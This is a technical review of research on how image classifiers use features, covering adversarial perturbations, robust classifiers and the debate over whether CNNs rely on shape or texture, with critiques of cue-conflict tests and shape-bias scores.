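A standard classifier's adversarial perturbations may look like noise and still be related to visible objects. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the patterns behind robust features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. Such a piece can be highly predictive but easy to alter, and on its own it may look meaningless to a person who would immediately recognise the whole animal. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to statistical quirks of the dataset that are unrelated to those patterns.

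To test this, Springer and colleagues combined two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features would help them learn the labels. They then tested the networks on images filtered through a robust classifier, where only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have failed.

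In the stricter version, with fixed targets, the networks scored 22 to 24 percent on filtered images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11 percent. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent, they scored 11 to 14 percent.

The ImageNet result supports a link between robust and non-robust features, but the CIFAR-10 result hardly does. Both results depend on the filter removing every non-robust feature that isn't tied to a robust one. Crawford and colleagues later inferred that filtered images still contain non-robust features, so the networks may have recognised those instead. If Springer and colleagues are right, a perturbation towards "cat" could have a describable cause that nobody can see in the perturbation. To describe it, someone would have to work out which visible pattern the altered pieces belong to.

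### Images that divide robust classifiers

A person may also see one thing in a readable edit while the classifier responds to another. Reznik and colleagues looked for such differences using images on which two robust classifiers disagree. They used a GAN, a type of generative model, and four classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for GAN inputs that produced images one classifier confidently labeled, for example, "lion" and the other "golden retriever". They kept 1,008 images and showed each to ten people from a group of 60, who had to choose between the two labels.

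Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time on the images designed to test it. The four figures average exactly 50.0 percent, and the design guarantees an average of about 50. The two classifiers compared on each image always give different answers, and a person can choose only one of them, so every choice counts for one classifier and against the other. Four classifiers that agreed with people on nearly every ordinary photograph would get the same average if the search found the rare images on which they disagreed.

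Reznik and colleagues answer that the design did not force any particular classifier to score 50 percent. In simulations where people's choices followed the predictions of one of the four, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent on its own test images. The real scores therefore show that none of the four matched people much better than the others, but they do not measure how often the classifiers as a group disagree with people.

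A better measure is how often people agreed with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The study's design did not force this 14-point gap. Reznik and colleagues also found no sign that the more robust of these 17 classifiers agreed with people more often. The images were made to divide robust classifiers, so the figures probably overstate the disagreement on ordinary pictures.

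Robust classifiers seem to classify images more like people than standard ones do. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with digits and small photographs, *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020). When a robust and a standard model disagreed about an image, people tended to side with the robust one. When two robust models disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image.

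Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the fact that robust training only controls a classifier's answers close to the training images. Their own images did not have to stay close to any photograph, and the large perturbations that Tsipras and colleagues used also went well beyond the training limit. That far from the training images, a person may easily recognise a dog's muzzle in an edit but misread its effect, because the classifier treats the muzzle as evidence for "lion".

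### Which classifier the edit explains

Even when a person reads an edit correctly, the edit explains only the classifier that produced it. An artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows how much an explanation can miss when a robust classifier is used to explain a standard one. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95 percent of the time, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

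A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99 percent of the time, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting every feature by 0.08. Robust training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95 percent of the time. Its gradient points to that one feature, which anyone could name. Explaining the averaging classifier by the same feature would be wrong, because that classifier uses the 10,000 weak features and ignores the strong one.

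Real classifiers probably differ less sharply, but the trade-off is similar. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, robust training also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Someone who needs readable edits can use the robust classifier for the task and accept lower accuracy. If they keep the standard classifier, a readable edit from a robust one is at best indirect evidence about the standard one. The same is true of diffusion-model edits guided by a robust classifier.

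One partial check is to run the standard classifier on the edited image. If its prediction changes too, it also responds to something in the visible edit. This may happen often, since Springer and colleagues report that perturbations computed on robust classifiers transfer better than those computed on standard ones. But the check cannot measure how much the standard classifier also depends on the features that robust training removed, because the edit was not designed to change them.

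## The style-transfer test of shape against texture

An adversarial perturbation targets a particular classifier, though it often fools others too. Style transfer lets an experimenter make visible edits without targeting any classifier, then show the same pictures to different classifiers and to people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used such pictures to test whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by their shape or their surface texture. In its best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent.

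At the time, the usual account was that a network's early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole shapes. Some findings did not fit this account. For example, networks still recognised pictures whose parts had been scrambled but did badly on sketches.

### Making pictures with two answers

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, they used patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only objects and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

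Geirhos and colleagues then used the method of Gatys and colleagues to redraw an object with the Gram-matrix statistics of a texture. The 160 object images and 48 texture images allow 7,680 combinations. The team made 1,280 of them, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these, the shape and the texture came from the same category, so there was no conflict to score. The other 1,200 were the cue-conflict images.

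Ten people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second, then a flash of noise meant to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told participants there was no right or wrong answer. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same pictures. The researchers converted the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

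### Calculating shape bias

An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. If $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match each cue, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that matched the shape in 11.7 percent of the 1,200 images (about 140) and the texture in 48.4 percent (about 581). Its shape bias is therefore 140/721, or roughly 19 percent. The score excludes the other 479 images, on which the network's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

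In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. Among the networks, AlexNet scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also preferred texture, and so did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

These scores can differ between trained networks of the same design. The AlexNet that Hermann and colleagues trained had a shape bias of 28.2 percent, compared with 42.9 percent in the original study. They also point out that style transfer relies on the activations of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images are not independent of the networks under test. VGG-16 had the lowest score in both studies, and it belongs to the same family as the network that Gatys and colleagues used. That may be a coincidence, but the procedure does preserve exactly the texture statistics that a VGG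 network responds to.

Geirhos and colleagues also made pictures with conflicting shape and texture without style transfer, by cutting an object's silhouette out of a texture picture. People again preferred shape. The networks' bias toward texture was weaker than with the style-transfer pictures, although the silhouette pictures are harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

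### From winning a conflict to being relied on

The tested networks usually follow texture when style transfer makes it conflict with shape. The experiment measures which cue a network prefers, as the earlier example of a cat's outline filled with elephant hide illustrated, and a classifier may still rely on the other cue.

The score for people has a similar limit. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other participants to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. These participants still chose the shape much of the time. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the same data that the participants chose the right texture in only 14.2 percent of cases, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. People's shape bias of 96 percent is therefore partly due to their difficulty in recognising the transferred textures, and it doesn't show that they would ignore a leopard's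 spots in a photograph.

Measuring reliance would mean removing a single cue from ordinary photographs and counting the changed answers. Geirhos and colleagues tried something like this before they built images with conflicting cues. The networks recognised greyscale versions of the 160 objects as well as the coloured originals, so colour mattered little for these pictures. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. They may have needed the missing texture, but they had also never seen a silhouette or an edge drawing in training, and networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of image. Geirhos and colleagues built the conflicting images to avoid this problem, but those images measure a network's preference between cues rather than its reliance on one. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) and *On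 the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticise the images and the score, and both return to testing single cues.

### Training on repainted photographs

A preference for texture might come from the networks' design or from their training images. To separate the two, Geirhos and colleagues gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This kept the object's shape but made its texture useless for predicting the class. They used a different, faster style-transfer method than for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test merely by getting used to one technique.

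They first checked that the repainting had removed local cues. They used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet had the right class among its top five answers 70.0 percent of the time. When trained and tested on the repainted version, the BagNet scored 10.0 percent and an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0 percent. Tiny patches of ordinary photographs therefore carry much information about the classes. An unrestricted network could rely on them, but these results do not show that it does.

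Training ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 percent, so its design does not prevent it from preferring shape. The next table compares four ways of training the same architecture. The corruption error summarises mistakes on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog; lower is better. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in a scene; higher is better.

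| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvements to shape, reasoning that noise, rain and snow easily distort a texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable. But the network with the 81 percent shape bias was trained only on repainted pictures, and the table shows no gain for it on any of the three measures. It did better than the standard network on noise and low contrast, but worse on most kinds of blur and on changes in brightness. In a separate set of distortions, it beat the standard network on almost everything except blur. The overall gains came from training on both repainted and ordinary pictures, which also gives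 a network more varied examples.

### Is shape the cause of robustness?

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape from that of variety. To encourage a network to use shape without varying the style of its training pictures, they converted photographs to black-and-white edge maps. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on these, then continued training on a mixture of edge maps and photographs. They trained other networks on repainted photographs, edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, or blends of a repainted edge map and the original photograph. All of them reached about 87 percent accuracy on undamaged pictures from 20 ImageNet classes.

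The test used 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to those 20 classes. The shape-bias column below is calculated from the two counts before it.

| Added training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
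| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blends of repainted edges and photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but slightly lowered its accuracy on damaged pictures. The most robust network was trained on the blends, and its shape bias was much weaker than that of the networks trained on repainted edge maps or repainted photographs. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles makes a network robust, as long as the pictures still resemble photographs, and that the stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product.

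They describe the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on repainted photographs, because it gave 46 shape answers to the other's 34. The original formula reverses the order, since the second network gave hardly any texture answers. Their description is supported by a different test, in which they cut pictures into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces. The edge-trained network still recognised 28 percent and the other 36 percent, which suggests that the first depended more on how the parts were arranged. Their main conclusion holds under either way of counting, because both give the same result when the edge-trained network is compared with one trained without added pictures. But the disagreement over the first comparison shows how loosely "more shape-biased" can be used. The counts are also small, since the test used only 100 images.

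Mummadi and colleagues also froze all the filters of a network trained on ordinary photographs and used repainted photographs to tune only the numbers that rescale the activations between layers. This raised the network's shape answers from 63 to 130 on a larger set of 400 images whose shape and texture conflicted. The filters must already have been picking up information about shape, but the original network gave it little weight.

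### Why standard training favours texture

Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the networks' activations. They trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to predict either the shape or the texture of conflicting images. It was correct 66.2 percent of the time for shape and 80.9 percent for texture, where chance is 6.25 percent. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to predict than texture. Much of this information was lost in the layers that produce the final answer. The results show that these networks encode shape, but not that they use it to classify images.

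The networks also easily learned to name shapes when trained to do so. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers therefore looked for the cause of the texture preference in how people train networks on ImageNet.

Random cropping was one cause of the bias toward texture. Standard training uses a randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area. A crop that small often cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Combining several changes to the appearance of the training pictures had a larger effect. Each row of the next table adds one change to those above it.

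| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
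| Longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

By the end, the network relied more on shape than on texture, although it had never seen a repainted photograph. Its accuracy on human-drawn sketches also rose from 22.4 to 30.5 percent. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by more than five percentage points, which suggests that texture helps with ImageNet. For example, coat texture can help distinguish the dozens of similarly shaped dog breeds in the dataset.

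The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with methods that use no labels, then fitted the final layers to ImageNet in each case. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 percent, against 21.9 for the supervised one. The difference came almost entirely from texture matches, which fell from 48.2 to 29.8 percent, while shape matches barely rose, from 13.5 to 14.2. A higher shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising texture and hardly any better at recognising shape. Contrastive training reached a shape bias of 37.0 percent, but supervised training with the same alterations to the pictures reached 40.4, so the alterations probably explain most of that gain.

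Replacing convolution with self-attention made little difference either. In a matched comparison the attention network scored 20.2 percent and the convolutional one 23.2.

### Scores for newer networks

Few people would now choose the networks measured in 2018 for a new system. Many newer networks are vision transformers, often trained on images paired with text. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 60 percent for a large one, CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained to match images with their captions.

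They also tested vision-language models, which pass the output of such an image network to a language model and can answer questions about a picture. The models saw the 1,200 original images with a lettered list of the 16 categories and had to choose the best description. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent. When asked for a short caption instead, most gave similar results. The set included GPT-4V and the first Gemini Pro Vision, which their developers have since replaced, so these scores may not hold for current models. The scores still show that the original four networks' strong preference for texture was not a general property of machine image recognition.

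Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adding a language model moves decisions towards shape, but their comparison of 11 vision-language models with the models' own image networks supports this only weakly. Four models differed significantly from their image networks, by 3.9 to 9.5 points, two towards shape and two towards texture. Most of the improvement over ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from the image network.

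The wording of the question had a clearer effect. Gavrikov and colleagues lowered the shape-bias score to 49 percent by asking about texture and raised it to 72 percent by asking about shape, with little change in how often the answer matched one of the two cues. The images and the model weights stayed the same, so information about both shape and texture must have been available throughout. For a model that takes instructions, a shape-bias score therefore describes its response to one particular prompt.

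More recent work suggests the same but does not give comparable scores. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the activations of several recent vision transformers still distinguished objects from backgrounds in images with randomised textures. This finding concerns what the networks represent, and the paper does not rule out that they also use texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a set of small images whose shape and texture conflicted, and that training with language moved them markedly towards shape.

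### Imitating the development of infant vision

The blur, noise and colour distortion that Hermann and colleagues used resemble what a young child sees. Newborns have blurred vision, poor sensitivity to contrast and weak colour perception, all of which improve over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned measurements of this development into a training schedule. Training starts with heavily degraded pictures, which gradually become sharper, richer in contrast and more colourful until they match the vision of a 25-year-old. In one version, each pass through the training data represented two months of life.

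Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. When trained on normal pictures throughout, the network had a shape bias of 34 percent and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. A mild version of the schedule raised shape bias to 70 percent and accuracy to 65.0 percent. A balanced version raised shape bias to 83 percent but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90 percent, within the human range. The balanced version also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

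Maturing contrast sensitivity had the largest effect. Training with it gave a shape bias of 73 percent, compared with 41 percent for maturing sharpness alone and 85 percent for all three changes together. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest contrasts in a blurred picture tend to mark the overall structure of objects, while weak contrasts mostly carry texture. A network trained on the same levels of degradation in random order had a weaker shape bias. Most of the comparisons use a single trained network per condition, so small differences between them mean little.

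Lu and colleagues say their network relies on shape more strongly than any previously reported, and it did so more than every other network they compared, including large vision-language models. But Gavrikov and colleagues had already described classifiers built from image-generating models as reaching human levels of reliance on shape, so the claim depends on which kinds of classifier are included.

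The study also tested whether a high shape-bias score carries over to pictures without a style-transfer conflict. It used scenes, such as landscapes, whose elements together form a hidden shape, and counted how often a network identified the shape. A standard ResNet-50 did so 8.7 percent of the time. A network trained on repainted photographs did so only 14.3 percent of the time, although such networks are among the most shape-biased on the original test. Its activations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. The network trained on the infant schedule tuned for shape identified the hidden shape 36.2 percent of the time.

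## Tests that remove or isolate one visual cue

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference by removing one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut each picture into 36 pieces and shuffled them. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. Kim and colleagues instead showed networks one cue at a time, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised shape and texture about equally well.

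Both results weaken the claim that CNNs depend mainly on texture. But the two edits in the first test differ greatly in strength, and the second test uses different objects for shape and for texture.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the original experiment. The first is that style transfer carries over colour, contours and parts of silhouettes as well as texture. If a network labels a boat filled with chair texture as "chair", it may have recognised a piece of a chair.

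Kim and colleagues tested for this leakage by comparing networks' accuracy on each class of cue-conflict image with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue was also related to shape. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, accuracy on the shape cue would correlate with accuracy on both kinds of drawing, and accuracy on the texture cue would correlate with neither.

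The second objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. CNNs add up local evidence across the picture, so this gives the texture's class more evidence. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by gradually fading the background to white. They gave a network an anchor image, one image with the same shape and one with the same texture, and counted the image whose activations were more like the anchor's as the network's choice. With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape only 2 percent of the time. With white backgrounds it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and vision transformers chose shape 70 to 80 percent of the time.

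An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape in this test, which suggests that overlapping pixels can produce a high score. But the trained networks still chose shape more often than chance when Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions. They also saw a similar background effect when they had supervised networks classify the images, as the original experiment did.

The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, so someone unsure which cue to follow might have matched the outline to an icon. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but they did not repeat the cue-conflict test using written names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

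Kim and colleagues add that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. In one, elephant texture almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of the images. The participants named the shape correctly 78 percent of the time and the texture 42 percent. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

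$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is how often two participants gave the same answer and $P_e$ how often they would do so by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. With 16 equally common answers, a kappa of 0.29 means that two people chose the same texture label only about a third of the time.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

The shape-bias score is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. In Kim and colleagues' example, a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same 80 percent shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, as it did for the rotation-trained network that Hermann and colleagues measured.

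Damaging a network can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less precision, down to two bits per weight. ImageNet accuracy fell and the shape-bias score rose.

Their other criticism is that the test considers only 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a correct one. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, the answers of the CNNs in their study matched the shape in 4 percent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 percent, so most matched neither. The restriction therefore makes networks seem better at recognising these images than they are. But it does not explain their texture bias, since allowing every label lowered ResNet-50's shape bias only from 22.2 to 19.4 percent.

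The shape-bias score also depends on how much detail reaches the network. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large vision transformer trained on images and captions, which had a shape bias of 60 percent. Blurring the test images steadily raised its score, with no change to its weights. Loss of detail could also explain the near-human scores of some classifiers built from image-generating models. One of them, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99 percent. It first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture, and Wolff and colleagues found that this could account for its high score. Researchers had previously suggested that the score came from learning to generate images.

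### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by editing ordinary photographs. They took 50 pictures for each of 16 categories and made four edited versions of each:

- To remove global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To remove local shape as well, they used a six-by-six grid. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 37 pixels across.
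- To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur or grass but blurs strong edges less than an ordinary blur does.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each picture in only one of its five versions, for a fifth of a second, and chose a category from a list. The networks classified the same pictures. The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

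| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
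| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling 36 pieces reduced performance the most, both for people and for every network. Burgert and colleagues infer that the dependence on texture reported in the original experiment may have been dependence on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training.

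Some design choices affect these numbers. The pictures were mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, so they are unusually easy for that network. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 50 percent. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top choice whatever its probability, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36 percent on the 36-piece pictures instead of 28.

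Texture also mattered more when the network had to make finer distinctions. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 percent of its accuracy without texture and 24 percent without local shape. Local shape mattered more in 88 percent of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, for which shuffling reduced accuracy unusually little.

A test that removes one cue can miss a network's reliance on it when another cue provides the same information. A network that answers "cat" whenever it recognises either the outline or the fur would keep all its accuracy after losing one cue and none after losing both. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by removing two cues at a time. Networks did best when only shape remained, did worse when only texture remained, and lost almost all their accuracy when only colour remained.

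### Unequal doses and artificial edges

To compare the effects of two edits, we need to know how much of each cue each edit removed. Burgert and colleagues estimated the remaining texture from fine detail and local variation in brightness, and the remaining shape from how well the edges matched those of the original. With the original picture scoring 1 for each cue, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling 36 pieces left all of the texture but only 0.18 of the shape, so they were comparing the loss of about half the texture with the loss of most of the shape.

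A stronger filter would not solve the problem. A box blur cut texture to 0.19, close to the level in the shuffling test, but also cut shape to 0.36. No filter tested removed that much texture without also removing most of the shape.

The scale is imperfect because the shape measure compares edges position by position. If shuffling moves an eye to another part of the picture without cutting it, the eye counts as lost, although a network could still recognise it. The 0.18 figure therefore probably understates how much local shape survives.

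Shuffling also creates straight edges where unrelated pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips along these seams onto the unshuffled picture. With an eight-by-eight grid, the strips alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54 percent, and full shuffling reduced it to 7 percent. They rightly conclude that the seams cannot explain the whole effect, but the strips alone account for about half of the loss. Some of that half may be due to shape, since the strips also interrupt real contours.

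If accuracy fell in proportion to the amount of a cue removed, the main experiment would imply a loss of 43 percentage points from removing all the texture and 88 from removing all the shape. If seams caused half of the loss from shuffling, the figure for shape would drop to 44. There is no reason to expect exact proportionality, but this rough calculation shows that the 80 and 28 percent results are compatible with roughly equal reliance on the two cues.

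The seams also complicate the comparison between networks. With the strips alone, ConvNeXt V2 lost only 9 percent of its accuracy, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 46 percent, so part of the newer network's advantage is tolerance for artificial edges. This tolerance may come from training. According to Burgert and colleagues' list of training settings, every network that kept more than 60 percent of its accuracy on the 36-piece pictures had trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. They list no CutMix for EfficientNet or the two other CNNs that kept less than 43 percent. ConvMixer trained with CutMix but kept only 44 percent, so CutMix alone is not enough. Burgert and colleagues warn that training on pictures with similar alterations may affect the results.

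### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on photographs, medical images and satellite images, using five datasets of each kind. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

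A network that falls from 90 to 50 percent on ten classes scores 0.5.

Removing shape reduced performance most on photographs. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the medical datasets, which included tissue samples and skin lesions. One dataset of chest X-rays had no colour to remove. Networks trained on satellite images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture, probably because classes such as farmland are mostly repeating surface patterns.

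These differences are good evidence against a fixed preference built into CNNs, because the architecture was the same throughout. They are weaker evidence about the exact ranking of the cues in each field, because Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of their edits only on ImageNet photographs. A filter that leaves a dog's outline nearly intact could erase a car ten pixels long in a satellite image, and that loss of shape would then be counted as reliance on texture.

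### Showing one cue alone

Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures, each showing either an object's shape or its texture. For shape, they cut an object out of its background, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. They used ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries.

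People named 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures correctly. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the cue-conflict images. However, the comparison favours the new pictures because participants had to find only one cue in each, but two in each cue-conflict image.

To score a network, Kim and colleagues rank all its possible answers and find the position $r_i$ of the correct one for each of $N$ pictures. The score is

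$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

which they calculate separately for shape and texture. A network that ranks the right answer first, second and fourth on three pictures scores $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 \approx 0.58$. Unlike the shape-bias score, these two numbers can rise or fall together.

| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Original shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.563 | 0.568 | 22.2% |
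| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.831 | 0.674 | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and repainted photographs | 0.725 | 0.514 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, strong robust training | 0.429 | 0.503 | 73.8% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.052 | 0.719 | 6.5% |

Modern training made ResNet-50 much better at recognising shape and somewhat better at recognising texture, but its shape bias on the original measure fell slightly. Robust training produced a network with a strong shape bias on that measure, but the network recognised both isolated cues less well than the standard one. Its shape bias may be high because it lost more sensitivity to texture than to shape in the cue-conflict images.

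The standard ResNet-50's nearly equal scores come from outlines of hourglasses and patches of strawberry. Harder textures or easier shapes would change the balance, so the scores do not show that the network relies equally on both cues in ordinary photographs. When Kim and colleagues used classes without such a distinctive shape or texture, the training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer produced significant changes. If the network recognises an outline on its own, the outline is sufficient for that answer, but the network might still need texture for other objects or give texture more weight when both cues are present.

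Kim and colleagues validate their test by checking that shape preference scores rise after training that should encourage shape preference. By this standard it does better than the tests of Tartaglini and Burgert, where scores mostly did not rise. But this validation assumes that the training does increase shape preference, which is part of what the test should establish. Mummadi and colleagues had already shown that two measures of shape use can rank the same two training methods differently.

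### The same pieces in a different order

Line drawings and shuffled photographs don't look like the pictures a network is normally given. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) changed an object's global shape while keeping both pictures recognisable. They made pairs of paintings from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

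A diffusion model creates both paintings at once. At each step it predicts which noise to remove to reveal a wolf in the first arrangement. It then rearranges the pieces and predicts which noise to remove to reveal an elephant. If these predictions are $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$, the combined prediction is

$$\epsilon = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon^{(2)}\big),$$

where $\Pi^{-1}$ returns the pieces to their first arrangement. Repeating this produces pieces that fit both animals.

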